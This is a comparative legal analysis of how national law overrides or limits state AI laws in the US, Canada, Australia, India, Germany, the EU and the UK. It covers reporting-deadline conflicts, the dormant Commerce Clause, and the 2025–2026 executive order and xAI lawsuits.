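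In the 1920s a federal award, a binding set of employment terms, gave engineering workers a 48-hour week. New South Wales passed a law for a 44-hour week with no loss of pay. Cowburn, an employee of Clyde Engineering, worked 44 hours, and the company deducted four hours' wages. The company could have obeyed both laws by paying him in full, but in 1926 the High Court ruled in its favour. Justice Isaacs reasoned that if the federal legislature intends its law to "cover the field", a state law on the same matter is inconsistent with it, whatever the state law's details.

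The test depends on what the federal Parliament intended, which it can state in the statute. In 1983 the High Court held that the federal Racial Discrimination Act covered its field, which invalidated New South Wales's race discrimination rules even though both laws had the same aim. Parliament had never wanted this, and within weeks it amended the Act to declare that state laws could operate alongside it and to treat this as having always been the case. The High Court accepted the declaration for the future, but in 1984 it ruled, four to three, that Parliament could not undo an invalidity that the constitution had already imposed. As a result, a student who had won a discrimination complaint under the state law lost his award.

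An Australian AI statute would therefore need, from the start, a clear clause on whether state laws still apply. Without one, a modest federal law on AI incidents might accidentally override stricter state laws.

### India's Article 254

Under Article 254 of the Indian constitution, a state law on a subject in the Concurrent List is void to the extent that it is repugnant to a national law. Indian courts, like Australian ones, may find two laws repugnant even if a person could easily obey both. In 2017 West Bengal passed a law on housing developers, copying much of it from a national act of the previous year. The Supreme Court struck it down in 2021, partly because Parliament had already dealt with the same subject.

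Article 254 also makes an unusual exception, allowing a state law that conflicts with an earlier national one to prevail within that state if the president of India assents to it. Tamil Nadu used this procedure to save jallikattu, a traditional sport in which young men try to hold on to a running bull. In 2014 the Supreme Court found the sport incompatible with the national law on cruelty to animals. After large protests in 2017, Tamil Nadu amended the national law as it applied there, the president assented, and in 2023 the Court upheld the amendment.

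The President gives or refuses assent on the advice of the national cabinet, so in practice a state needs the national government's agreement to depart from a national law. Parliament can also override the state's law at any time by passing a new one. The procedure may not be available for AI. It applies only to subjects in the Concurrent List, and the national government would probably base a frontier AI safety law on its residual power or its power over communications, which belong to Parliament alone.

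### Concurrent powers in Germany

Under Article 31 of the German constitution, federal law overrides state law, but courts seldom need this rule. Most economic subjects are concurrent, meaning that both levels can legislate on them, though Article 72 allows a state to do so only while, and to the extent that, the federation has not. Once the federation has regulated a matter exhaustively, the states have no power over it, and a state law on it is void whether or not it contradicts the federal one.

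Berlin froze the rents of about 1.5 million flats in 2020. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared the freeze void in 2021 because the federal civil code already contained a complete set of rules on how much landlords could charge. The Court did not need to consider whether a rent freeze was a good idea or whether landlords could comply with both laws.

Two features of Article 72 favour the Länder. For some subjects, including most economic regulation, the federation must show that it needs a national law to secure equivalent living conditions or legal or economic unity. For a few others, which include nature conservation and university admissions but not AI, a Land may depart from the federal law, and the newer law prevails.

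### Full harmonisation in the European Union

National courts in the European Union must set aside a national law that conflicts with Union law. Under minimum harmonisation, a member state may protect people more than Union law requires, but not less. Under full harmonisation, it may not provide more or less protection than the Union's rules do.

The AI Act follows the second model for most of what it covers. According to its first recital, the Act lets AI goods and services cross borders freely, so member states may not place "restrictions" on developing, selling or using AI unless the Act allows it (European Union, 2024). France could not, for example, require an extra safety certificate for medical AI that already meets the Act's requirements.

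The Act leaves several matters to member states. It does not apply to systems that a country uses only for military, defence or national security purposes. Member states may keep or pass laws that are more favourable to workers when employers use AI, and they may restrict facial recognition by the police more tightly than the Act does. According to another recital, the Act complements existing EU law in areas such as consumer protection, employment and product safety. A member state can also ask the European Commission to approve a stricter national rule under Article 114 of the treaty. For a new rule, it must cite new scientific evidence on the environment or the working environment and a problem specific to that country. This procedure resembles presidential assent in India, but on much narrower grounds.

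The EU AI Act places few or no duties on most AI systems, such as spam filters. Lawyers disagree about whether this means that member states may regulate those systems or that the EU chose to leave them free of further rules throughout the EU. The word "restrictions" in the Act's first recital supports the second reading, but recitals only help judges interpret a law and do not themselves impose rules.

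### What Italy added

Italy was the first member state to pass a general national law on AI, according to the law firm McDermott's *Italy becomes the first in Europe to set national AI rules* (2025). Law 132/2025, which appeared in the official journal, the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2025), took effect on 10 October 2025. Article 3 states that the law creates no new obligations beyond those in the AI Act for AI systems and general-purpose models. It nevertheless contains many rules that are not in the Act:

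- Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI.
- Doctors always make the medical decision, and patients have a right to know that AI is in use.
- Lawyers, accountants and other professionals may use AI only to support their own work, and must tell clients which systems they use.
- Judges alone interpret the law, weigh the evidence and decide cases.
- Employers must tell workers when they use AI, as an existing decree on employment information already provides.

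Italy's Law No. 132/2025 makes it a crime to spread deceptive AI-generated images, video or voices, punishable by one to five years in prison, according to *Italian Law No. 132/2025 as the First National Implementation Act* (Bokszczanin-Gołaś, 2026).

The two parts of the law are consistent if most of the additions are read as rules for people in certain roles. Italy already regulated doctors, judges and lawyers, and it now regulates their use of AI without regulating how developers build it. The rule on children is more open to challenge. Member states may set the age at which children can consent to the use of their data, but Italy's rule covers access to AI itself, which looks more like a restriction on use.

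Bokszczanin-Gołaś argues that by promising no new obligations, Italy gave up room that the AI Act leaves to member states in areas such as health and employment. She notes that the Polish and Spanish drafts contain no such promise. Yet she also finds that the Italian law's medical rules go beyond the Act, and warns that they could hold back useful tools, such as AI that screens for diabetic eye disease where specialists are scarce. Her first criticism seems overstated. The AI Act determines how much room a member state has, so Spain gains none by leaving out the promise, and the Italian parliament could repeal the promise at any time.

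The Commission can also object to a national law before it passes. In a November 2024 opinion on the Italian draft, it questioned whether the two agencies that would supervise AI were independent enough of the government, according to Bokszczanin-Gołaś. In later amendments to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union called on the Commission and national authorities to prevent overlaps and inconsistent enforcement when they apply national and sectoral laws.

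A member state that passed the sample law would have a weak case because the AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The best argument for a national law would concern models that a company trains but never releases, since the Act excludes most development work before a model reaches the market.

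### Fifteen days and 72 hours

Suppose a state has passed the sample law, with its 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents. The national legislature then passes a valid law that requires a report to a national agency within 72 hours and does not mention state laws. A developer discovers an incident at noon on 1 March. Its national report is due at noon on 4 March and its state report on 16 March.

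The table shows the likely result in each system if the national law instead forbids the developer to disclose the facts of an incident to anyone except the national agency, perhaps because those facts would help attackers. For the European Union, a member state takes the place of the state.

| | National law requires a report within 72 hours | National law forbids disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Both duties apply, unless federal regulation is thorough enough to occupy the field | State duty gives way (impossibility) |
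| Canada | Both duties apply | State duty gives way (contradiction) |
| Australia | State duty is invalid if the national law is meant to cover the field | State duty gives way (direct inconsistency) |
| India | State duty is probably void if both laws fall under the Concurrent List, but the state could pass it again with presidential assent | State duty gives way |
| Germany | State duty is void if the national rules on reporting are exhaustive | State duty gives way |
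| European Union | Member state's duty gives way | Member state's duty gives way, if the Union's ban is valid |

A developer can easily obey both the 72-hour national law and the state law by filing the national report by 4 March and sending the same facts to the state within the next 12 days. In Canada, that is enough for both laws to stand. In the United States, it rules out preemption for impossibility. A single reporting duty is also unlikely to occupy a field there, and a slower state report does not obstruct a national law meant to get reports quickly. Courts in Australia, India and Germany also consider how completely the national law covers reporting, so being able to obey both laws does not decide the question there.

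The American result can change when the state deadline is shorter than the federal one. New York and Illinois require reports within 72 hours. Suppose that Congress allows 15 days. A developer could still obey both laws by reporting to everyone within 72 hours. But if Congress chose 15 days to give engineers time to investigate before reporting, the state deadline would take that time away, much as a duty to fit airbags would have taken away Honda's choice. The developer would then have a good argument for obstacle preemption. The argument would be weak if Congress had only meant to set a latest date for reports. A Canadian court would also want evidence that Parliament meant to guarantee developers the full 15 days.

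The developer cannot obey both laws, because the state requires a report by 16 March and the national ban on disclosure forbids the developer from reporting to the state at all. The national law takes precedence in every system, though in the European Union the member state could first contest the ban, since the treaties make national security each member state's responsibility. In India, presidential assent is unlikely to keep the state's rule in force, because Parliament would probably base a secrecy law on its exclusive powers over defence and security.

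Even then, the rest of the sample law still applies in the United States and Canada. The developer must publish and follow its safety framework, and must report any incident, or fact about an incident, that the ban does not cover. A time limit on the ban could remove the conflict. If the ban lasted 10 days from discovery, it would end on 11 March, and the developer would have five days left to report to the state. If it lasted 30 days, it would end on 31 March, 15 days after the state's deadline. The state could not enforce that deadline, and would have to persuade a court that the duty to report survived without it. Canada's rule that a provincial law is inoperative only to the extent of the conflict would help a province argue that the report was due as soon as the ban ended.

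## Limits on state laws when the national legislature has not acted

Congress has passed no frontier safety law for SB 53 to conflict with, but SB 53 must still satisfy the Constitution's limits on how states may affect trade. A federation is usually a single market, which its states could break up by taxing each other's goods or setting rules that only local companies can meet. Many federations restrict such laws even where the national legislature has not acted.

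In the United States, this restriction is called the dormant Commerce Clause. Since the nineteenth century, the Supreme Court has inferred that the clause giving Congress power over commerce also invalidates some state laws, even when Congress has not acted. Congress can override the courts, either by prohibiting state laws they would uphold or by permitting laws they would strike down. In 1945, for example, it authorised the states to regulate and tax insurance in ways the clause might otherwise have barred.

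*State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), a memo that the law firm Arnold & Porter wrote for an industry group, divides dormant Commerce Clause doctrine into three parts: discrimination against other states' businesses, excessive burdens on trade, and regulation of conduct in other states.

### Discrimination against other states' businesses

A state may almost never favour its own businesses over competitors from elsewhere. Michigan and New York let local wineries ship wine straight to customers but made this difficult or impossible for wineries in other states, and in 2005 the Supreme Court struck down both sets of rules. A discriminatory law survives only if the state proves that the law serves a legitimate purpose that no neutral rule would serve. Maine met this test in 1986 for its ban on importing live baitfish, because parasites threatened its wild fish and nobody had a reliable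 way to inspect the shipments.

A state law can discriminate against out-of-state businesses even if its wording is neutral. Massachusetts gave better selling rights to wineries that produced no more than 30,000 gallons a year, and every winery in Massachusetts was within that limit. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2010.

A state law does not discriminate against interstate commerce merely because all the companies it hurts come from other states. Maryland banned oil producers from running petrol stations, and it had no oil producers of its own. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Exxon v Governor of Maryland* (1978) because other out-of-state companies could still run the stations.

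The sample law should pass this part of the test easily because it selects developers by computing power and revenue, regardless of location. If Illinois enacted it, the burden would fall mostly on companies in other states, as in *Exxon*. The $500 million threshold would look suspicious only if legislators had chosen it to spare an Illinois rival. A California version would be even safer, because several of the largest developers have their headquarters there.

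### Weighing burdens against benefits

Courts can strike down even a state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if it burdens interstate trade too much. The Supreme Court set the test in *Pike v Bruce Church* (1970). Bruce Church grew cantaloupes in Arizona and packed them at its plant in California, 31 miles away. An Arizona official ordered the company to pack them in Arizona, so that buyers would know the high-quality fruit came from there. To obey, the company would have had to build a second plant for about $200,000. The Court ruled for the company, holding that a neutral law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

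The Court has been strictest about transport. In 1945 it struck down Arizona's limit on train length, which forced railways to break up their trains at the border or run short ones in other states too. In 1959 it struck down an Illinois rule requiring curved mudguards on lorries. Arkansas required straight ones, so a driver crossing both states had to stop and change them. Notice & Comment's *Eliminating State Law “Obstruction” of National Artificial Intelligence Policy* suggests that the internet is a natural candidate for similar treatment because it is also an interlocking national system.

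### Pork and the rule on conduct in other states

In the 1980s Connecticut made out-of-state beer shippers promise that their prices there were no higher than in neighbouring states. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Healy v Beer Institute* (1989) and added that a state may not pass a law whose "practical effect" is to control conduct beyond its borders. Companies have relied on that statement ever since. Goldsmith and Volokh (2023) argue in *State Regulation of Online Behavior* that nobody can take it literally, because a company that does business in many states already has to learn and obey each one's tort, tax and privacy laws.

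The Supreme Court reconsidered the sentence in a case about Proposition 12, a Californian law that bans the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small for them to turn around. About 63 per cent of the state's voters approved it in 2018. California imports nearly all its pork. Two farming organisations sued, estimating that compliance would raise farmers' production costs by 9.2 per cent and that companies in other states would initially bear most of the increase. They conceded that the law treated Californian farmers no better than others.

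In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld Proposition 12. All nine justices rejected an "almost per se" rule against state laws that control commerce elsewhere. Justice Gorsuch read *Healy* and two similar cases as concerning states that had rigged prices to protect local sellers. He pointed out that many, perhaps most, state laws affect behaviour in other states. State income tax, for example, leads some people to move.

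The justices disagreed about *Pike*. To win under it, the producers had to show both that courts could weigh a 9.2 per cent rise in costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty and that the complaint described a substantial burden on trade between states.

| Justices | Could courts weigh these costs and benefits? | Did the complaint describe a substantial burden? |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No |
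| Barrett | No | Yes |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes |

In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), six justices thought courts could weigh the burden California's pork law placed on interstate commerce against the law's local benefits, and five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. Only four thought both, so the producers lost.

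Goldsmith and Volokh (2023), in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, expect lower courts to follow the opinion in *Ross* that Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor and Kagan shared, because it decides the case on the narrowest ground. Those justices extended *Exxon*, reasoning that the dormant Commerce Clause protects trade between states but not any company's preferred way of running its business. They said farmers could give all their pigs more space, keep separate herds for California, or stop selling there, and other farmers could replace those who left. Justice Kavanaugh answered that farmers had little choice but to comply, because California buys 13 per cent of the country's pork and separating the pigs was practically impossible.

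The Court left open in a footnote whether a state may directly regulate transactions that take place wholly outside it between people with no connection to it. In 1982 four justices had voted to strike down an Illinois law on company takeovers because it regulated sales of shares in this way. Gorsuch did not reject their reasoning but said it did not apply to Proposition 12, which covers only pork that companies choose to sell in California. He also noted that courts can limit the reach of state laws under other parts of the Constitution, such as the guarantee of due process.

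### Drug prices after the pork case

Drug makers have since won a case on the question that the footnote left open. Minnesota barred generic drug manufacturers from imposing excessive price increases on drugs that reach consumers in the state. Manufacturers usually sell to national wholesalers, often outside Minnesota, and the wholesalers resell to pharmacies. In *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an order that stopped Minnesota from enforcing the law against these manufacturers. The court found that the law controlled prices between two out-of-state companies, according to Mondaq's *Appeals Court Enjoins Minnesota Generics Pricing Law*. The O'Neill Institute's *A Setback for Prescription Drug Pricing* describes the ruling as one of the first major appellate decisions on extraterritoriality since *Ross*.

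The Congressional Research Service's *State Actions to Lower Drug Prices* reports that another appeals court had already struck down a similar Maryland law, while a federal court in Illinois refused to block that state's version. The drug makers appealed the Illinois ruling, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported them in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026).

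The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, is the most important appeals court for SB 53. In 2015 it struck down part of a California law that made sellers living in the state pay artists a royalty even when they resold a painting elsewhere. *Response of Appellee Association for Accessible Medicines* (Jay, 2025) argued that a later Ninth Circuit decision, *Flynt v Bonta* (2025), confirmed that states still may not directly regulate commerce in other states. Jay was representing the drug makers, but the footnote in *Ross* gives his argument some support.

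### From a borderless internet to location checks

State laws on websites raised the same problem in the 1990s. New York made it a crime to use the internet to send minors sexual material harmful to them. In *ALA v. Pataki* (1997), Judge Preska of the federal court for the Southern District of New York blocked the law with a preliminary injunction. She reasoned that website operators could not tell where their readers were, so anyone in the country who posted such material would have to obey New York's law. She also found the burden on interstate commerce excessive under *Pike*, because the law affected internet users everywhere.

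For a few years it seemed that states could not regulate the internet. Goldsmith and Sykes (2001) warned in *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause* that the reasoning in *Pataki* threatened nearly every state law on internet communications. Armond, in *State Internet Regulation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, identified *State v Heckel* (2001) as the first major decision to reach the opposite result. In that case, Washington's highest court upheld the state's ban on deceptive bulk email, which the state had enforced against a man in Oregon.

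Federal appeals courts later upheld Connecticut's rules on gift cards sold online (2007) and Kentucky's ban on price gouging, as applied to sales on Amazon (2021). In 2014 the Ninth Circuit let California require CNN to caption its online videos. CNN already showed different home pages to visitors from different countries, so it could caption videos for Californians and leave the rest of its site unchanged. Goldsmith and Volokh draw on such cases to argue that if a company can cheaply work out which state a customer is in, a state rule for local customers need not govern anyone else, and that judges should not assume the internet makes this impossible.

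In *Free Speech Coalition v Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires some pornography websites to check that visitors are adults. The Court ruled on First Amendment grounds and did not decide any question about interstate commerce, but the *Harvard Law Review* essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* draws on the case because the Court recognised that the internet had changed greatly since the 1990s. The essay argues that companies can now vary their services by state, that AI companies already do so to comply with privacy and consumer laws, and that challenges to state AI laws should therefore depend on evidence of actual burdens.

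The argument works well for a chatbot, because its maker can turn off a feature or display a warning in one state. It works less well for training, because a developer trains a model once, at great expense, and cannot sensibly train another for Illinois. The essay also claims that existing state AI laws do not purport to regulate conduct wholly outside the state. That claim is too strong for SB 53, which requires no connection with California.

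### A model trained in another state

The sample law has the same gap. Suppose Illinois enacts it and two companies train large models in Texas. One sells access to customers in Illinois. The other uses its model only in its own Texas offices and has no customers, staff or computers in Illinois. As written, the law would bind both companies.

The company that sells in Illinois would argue that the state is supervising a laboratory in Texas. Its safety framework covers how its engineers test a model and guard the weights, and Illinois could penalise it for a lapse that happened entirely in Texas. Wharton's *The Colorado AI Act, xAI, and the DOJ* reports that xAI made a similar complaint about Colorado's AI law in April 2026. Proposition 12 let farmers keep their old pens for pork sold elsewhere, but a developer cannot follow one set of laboratory safety practices for Illinois and another for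 everyone else. The company would add that Illinois, like Minnesota, is controlling what happens before the local sale.

Illinois would reply that Proposition 12 also governed barns in other states, and that all nine justices refused to strike it down for that reason alone. The sample law requires a document and occasional reports, as state securities laws have long required disclosures from companies whose shares are sold locally. It does not set prices or tell the company whom to sell to. Protecting people in Illinois from an engineered disease or a cyberattack, which could harm them wherever the developer had trained the model, is also a stronger local interest than disapproval of how farmers treat pigs in Iowa.

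Current precedent favours Illinois against this company. Illinois could strengthen its position by applying the duties only to developers that offer their models in the state, which would make the duties a condition of selling there, as in Proposition 12.

*Pike* is unlikely to help the company much. One published framework can satisfy every state with a similar law, and a developer facing several reporting deadlines can meet them all by filing at the earliest. The cost would be far smaller than the 9.2 per cent rise in production costs that four justices did not consider a substantial burden. The result could change if states made contradictory demands, as with the mudguards. For example, one state might require developers to publish the results of dangerous-capability tests while another forbade it for security reasons. The company could also argue that the benefit is not "local" because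 most of it goes to people outside Illinois, but preventing a disaster in Illinois would be a local benefit.

The company that stays in Texas has a much better case. Illinois would be regulating out-of-state conduct by a company with no connection to Illinois, much like the takeover law in the footnote. Illinois could argue that the model might escape its developer's control and cause harm in Chicago. But courts have usually let states punish out-of-state conduct only if it was meant to cause harm within their borders and did so, and the sample law would penalise a careless developer before anyone was hurt. A court would probably leave the law standing but refuse to apply it to this company, or read it as covering only developers with some link to Illinois. New York's act avoids the problem because it covers only models with some link to the state.

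Some commentators want stricter limits. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* bases the ban on extraterritorial legislation on several clauses of the Constitution, which matters because *Ross* rejected only a broad rule under the Commerce Clause. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues that some state proposals may be invalid under existing doctrine. Frazier (2026) goes furthest. In *The Obstruction Doctrine*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, he proposes a doctrine against state laws that stand in the way of a national approach to AI, and bases it on more than a century of Supreme Court decisions. He admits that the principle has had no name until now, and it would be hard to reconcile with the "extreme caution" the Supreme Court advised in *Ross*.

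### Australia and Canada

Section 92 of the Australian constitution requires trade among the states to be "absolutely free". Judges struggled for decades with those words, which could have invalidated almost any regulation of business. In *Cole v Whitfield* (1988) the High Court read them more narrowly, in a way close to the American rule on discrimination against interstate trade. Tasmania had prosecuted a dealer for possessing crayfish below its minimum size, although he had bought them legally in South Australia. The Court unanimously upheld the prosecution because the limit applied to all crayfish, and inspectors could not protect Tasmania's own stocks if they had to work out where each animal came from.

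The Court has been less tolerant of laws that protect local companies. In 1990 it struck down a South Australian law that set a much higher deposit on an interstate brewer's throwaway beer bottles than on the refillable bottles local brewers preferred. In 2008 it struck down Western Australia's ban on betting exchanges, which had kept out Betfair, an online company licensed in Tasmania. The sample law does not protect local companies, so section 92 would probably not affect it.

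Canadian provinces face a stricter territorial limit, because section 92 of Canada's constitution lets them legislate on civil rights only "in the province". In the early 1970s Manitoba tried to use a provincial law to make companies in Ontario and Saskatchewan pay for mercury that flowed down rivers and contaminated its fish. In 1975 the Supreme Court of Canada refused, by four votes to three, to apply the law to them. A province that used the sample law against a laboratory in San Francisco would face the same objection, although a developer with customers in the province would have a closer connection to it than the polluters had to Manitoba.

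### The United Kingdom Internal Market Act

European Union law once stopped the nations of the United Kingdom from putting up trade barriers against each other. After Brexit, Westminster replaced it with the United Kingdom Internal Market Act 2020. Under the Act's mutual recognition rule, goods that can lawfully be sold in the part of the UK where they were made or first imported can be sold in every other part. Scotland can still ban a product, but shops there may sell it if it was made in or first imported into England and is lawful there. UK ministers can exclude a subject from the Act, and although they must ask the devolved governments for consent, they can go ahead without it.

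Scotland's deposit return scheme shows how this works. In 2020 the Scottish Parliament approved a 20p deposit on drinks in cans and in plastic and glass bottles, which customers would get back when they returned the container. Mutual recognition under the Act would have left the Scottish rules valid but let sellers bring in English drinks with no deposit, so the scheme could not work without an exclusion. In May 2023 UK ministers offered a temporary one, on condition that Scotland left out glass and matched the schemes planned for the rest of the country. The Scottish government had already delayed the launch from August 2023 to March 2024, and in June it postponed it again, to October 2025 at the earliest. It blamed the conditions, but many drinks companies had also opposed the scheme.

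The sample law would fare better, if it got past the limits on Scotland's powers described earlier. Access to a model over the internet is probably a service, and mutual recognition for services covers only requirements to get permission before trading. The sample law has no such requirement, so Scotland would mainly have to avoid discriminating, directly or in effect, against companies from other parts of the United Kingdom.

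### Free movement in the European Union

The European Union's treaties generally forbid member states from restricting imports from one another. In *Cassis de Dijon* (1979), the Court of Justice ruled that Germany could not keep out a French blackcurrant liqueur for containing less alcohol than German law required. Member states can justify a restriction by aims such as public health or consumer protection, but it must be proportionate. European judges regularly ask whether a milder rule would have achieved the same aim, unlike the American justices who refused to weigh the benefits of Proposition 12.

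The Union also checks national rules before they take effect. Under a 2015 directive, a member state must send the Commission its draft technical rules on products and online services, then wait at least three months while the Commission and other member states comment. An objection can extend the wait. The Commission issued its 2024 opinion on Italy's draft AI law under this procedure. Since a 1996 case about Belgian burglar alarms, national courts have had to refuse to apply technical rules that a government did not submit to the Commission. American states have no such duty, so a company usually has to wait for a state law to pass and then sue.

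Online services have additional protection because the member state where a company is established normally supervises it. Austria required large platforms to set up complaint procedures for illegal content, and Google, Meta and TikTok, which are established in Ireland, objected. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that Austria could not impose general duties of this kind on services from other member states. So a French version of the sample law would probably not bind a developer that served French customers through an Irish subsidiary, even without the AI Act.

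## What a national executive can do without a statute

On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to try to give companies relief from state AI laws faster than a lawsuit or an act of Congress could. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the federal agencies under him. It can change what those agencies do, but it does not override state law on its own.

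### Presidents and state law

The Supreme Court enforced that limit in *Medellín v Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had found that the United States denied Mexican prisoners their right to contact a consulate, and President George W. Bush told state courts to review the cases. Texas refused to review the case of José Medellín, who was on death row. The Court ruled six to three for Texas because the president could not turn an international obligation into domestic law without Congress.

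Presidents have a stronger case for overriding state law without a statute when they have made an agreement with another country. In *American Insurance Association v Garamendi* (2003), insurers challenged a California law that made them disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Second World War. The federal government had agreed with Germany that a voluntary fund would settle Holocaust-era claims. The Court struck down the state law, five to four, because it interfered with this federal policy, even though no federal statute overrode it. A president who negotiated an agreement on what frontier developers disclose could try the same argument against SB 53. Trump's order mentions a race with adversaries but isn't based on such an agreement.

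Some national executives can stop a state law directly. In 2023 the UK government blocked a Scottish bill on changing legal gender, using a Scotland Act power that no minister had used before. Canada's constitution lets the federal cabinet cancel a provincial statute within a year, though it last did so in 1943 and many lawyers consider the power dead. The American constitution contains no such veto. James Madison wanted Congress to have one, but the 1787 Constitutional Convention rejected the idea.

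### The order

The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives three reasons for acting against state laws: fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups; some states push companies to build ideological bias into their models; and some regulate beyond their borders. The concern about the number of rules has some basis, since legislators in all 50 states introduced AI bills in 2025, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Trump preferred a "minimally burdensome" national standard from Congress, and he ordered his officials to act against the most onerous state laws until Congress passed one.

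| Tool | Legal basis cited in the order | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A Justice Department task force to sue states | None beyond the president's general authority | 10 January 2026 |
| A Commerce Department list of "onerous" state AI laws | A statute on the work of its telecommunications agency | 11 March 2026 |
| Conditions on leftover broadband grants | The statute that created the grants | 11 March 2026 |
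| A Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a disclosure standard for AI models | None | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list |
| A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on deceptive AI | The ban on unfair and deceptive practices in the FTC Act | 11 March 2026 |

The president also asked two advisers to draft a bill for Congress. He told them not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, on data centres (apart from general permitting reforms) or on a state's own use of AI. Those exceptions apply only to the draft bill, so the task force and the agencies do not have to follow them.

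### The task force and the Colorado lawsuit

The attorney general set up the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026, a day before the deadline. Under her memo, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the members come from the department's senior offices and its Civil Division, and their sole job is to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with the president's policy.

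A judge cannot strike down a state law merely for conflicting with executive policy, because that policy is not law. The Justice Department has to show that the state law violates the Constitution or is overridden by a federal statute. When the department sued Arizona over immigration, it relied on extensive federal immigration law, and in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down most of the challenged provisions. There is no comparable body of federal law on AI. The department is therefore left with constitutional claims, such as that a state law unduly burdens interstate trade, which a well-funded developer could bring without its help.

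The Justice Department has since sided with Elon Musk's company xAI in two lawsuits. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the only state law Trump's order singled out. It required companies that build or use AI for major decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to avoid "algorithmic discrimination", which included unintended effects on groups such as women and ethnic minorities. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the Act took effect. The company claimed that the Act would force it to change its models' output, was too vague to follow, reached beyond Colorado and denied people equal protection of the laws.

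The Justice Department joined the lawsuit against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law on 24 April, relying on equal protection. It argued that companies would have to treat people differently by race or sex to even out their results. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the department also attacked an exemption for systems that companies use "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", saying it authorised intentional discrimination without the justification the Constitution requires. The department may have chosen to argue equal protection partly because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general join private suits on that ground.

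Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that Harmeet Dhillon, the assistant attorney general, said states such as Colorado were coercing companies into making harmful products that advance a far-left worldview. It also reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said models should not have to alter truthful output to comply with diversity rules. Neither mentioned that federal employment law has itself treated some unintended disparities as discrimination since 1971. A ruling that Colorado may not do so would put part of that law in doubt.

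The parties then agreed that xAI would wait to request an injunction until Colorado's attorney general had finished writing rules under the Act. He promised, for xAI only, not to enforce the Act until the court had ruled on that request (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

No ruling was needed, because on 14 May Colorado replaced the Act with a narrower one, Senate Bill 26-189, before the original was due to take effect on 30 June. The new law still applies to companies that use automated tools for high-stakes decisions in employment, lending, insurance, healthcare or education (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026). The lawsuit probably contributed to the change, but legislators had already postponed the Act in 2025 because of complaints from business.

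No court ruled on whether Colorado or the national government has authority over AI, or on any of the other claims. The department got much of what it wanted from a state legislature, which can change the law again.

### The Minnesota lawsuit

Minnesota's law against "nudification" bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users turn a photograph of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing an intimate body part that the original didn't show. Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue. The state Senate passed the law unanimously and only one House member opposed it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

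xAI, which makes the image tool Grok Imagine, sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026. The law was due to take effect on 1 August. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a case tracker, lists a single legal theory, that the law is too broad and restricts speech because of its content. Unlike the Colorado complaint, it contains no claim about interstate trade. In August the Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

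Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI an injunction on 4 September. He reasoned that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. He found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win the case.

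xAI appealed the same day, and the state then lost the advantage. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while the case continues, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so it is hard to tell whether the judges doubted the law itself or only Judge Frank's view of the delay.

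Minnesota said it had passed the measure to combat a flood of child sexual abuse material from products like Grok Imagine. xAI replied that its tool has rigorous protections and that the company sues users who evade them. Trump told his advisers to leave child safety, among other subjects, to the states when they drafted a bill, yet his Justice Department backed xAI. The department could answer that no state law, whatever its subject, may violate the First Amendment.

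If xAI wins its free speech claim, Minnesota will lose a power, but Congress will not gain it, because the First Amendment binds both. The same is true of the equal protection claim in Colorado. These lawsuits can overturn a state's rule, but they cannot create the single national standard the president wants.

The Justice Department's work on AI now extends beyond state laws. In November it created a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. The task force is also the department's main link to a White House body called the Super Intelligence Force, according to Dille (2026) in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

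### The missing list

The Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state laws was supposed to guide the rest of the campaign, and the department had to refer some of those laws to the task force. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. Frontier safety laws, including the sample law, could fall into the second category because they require companies to publish information.

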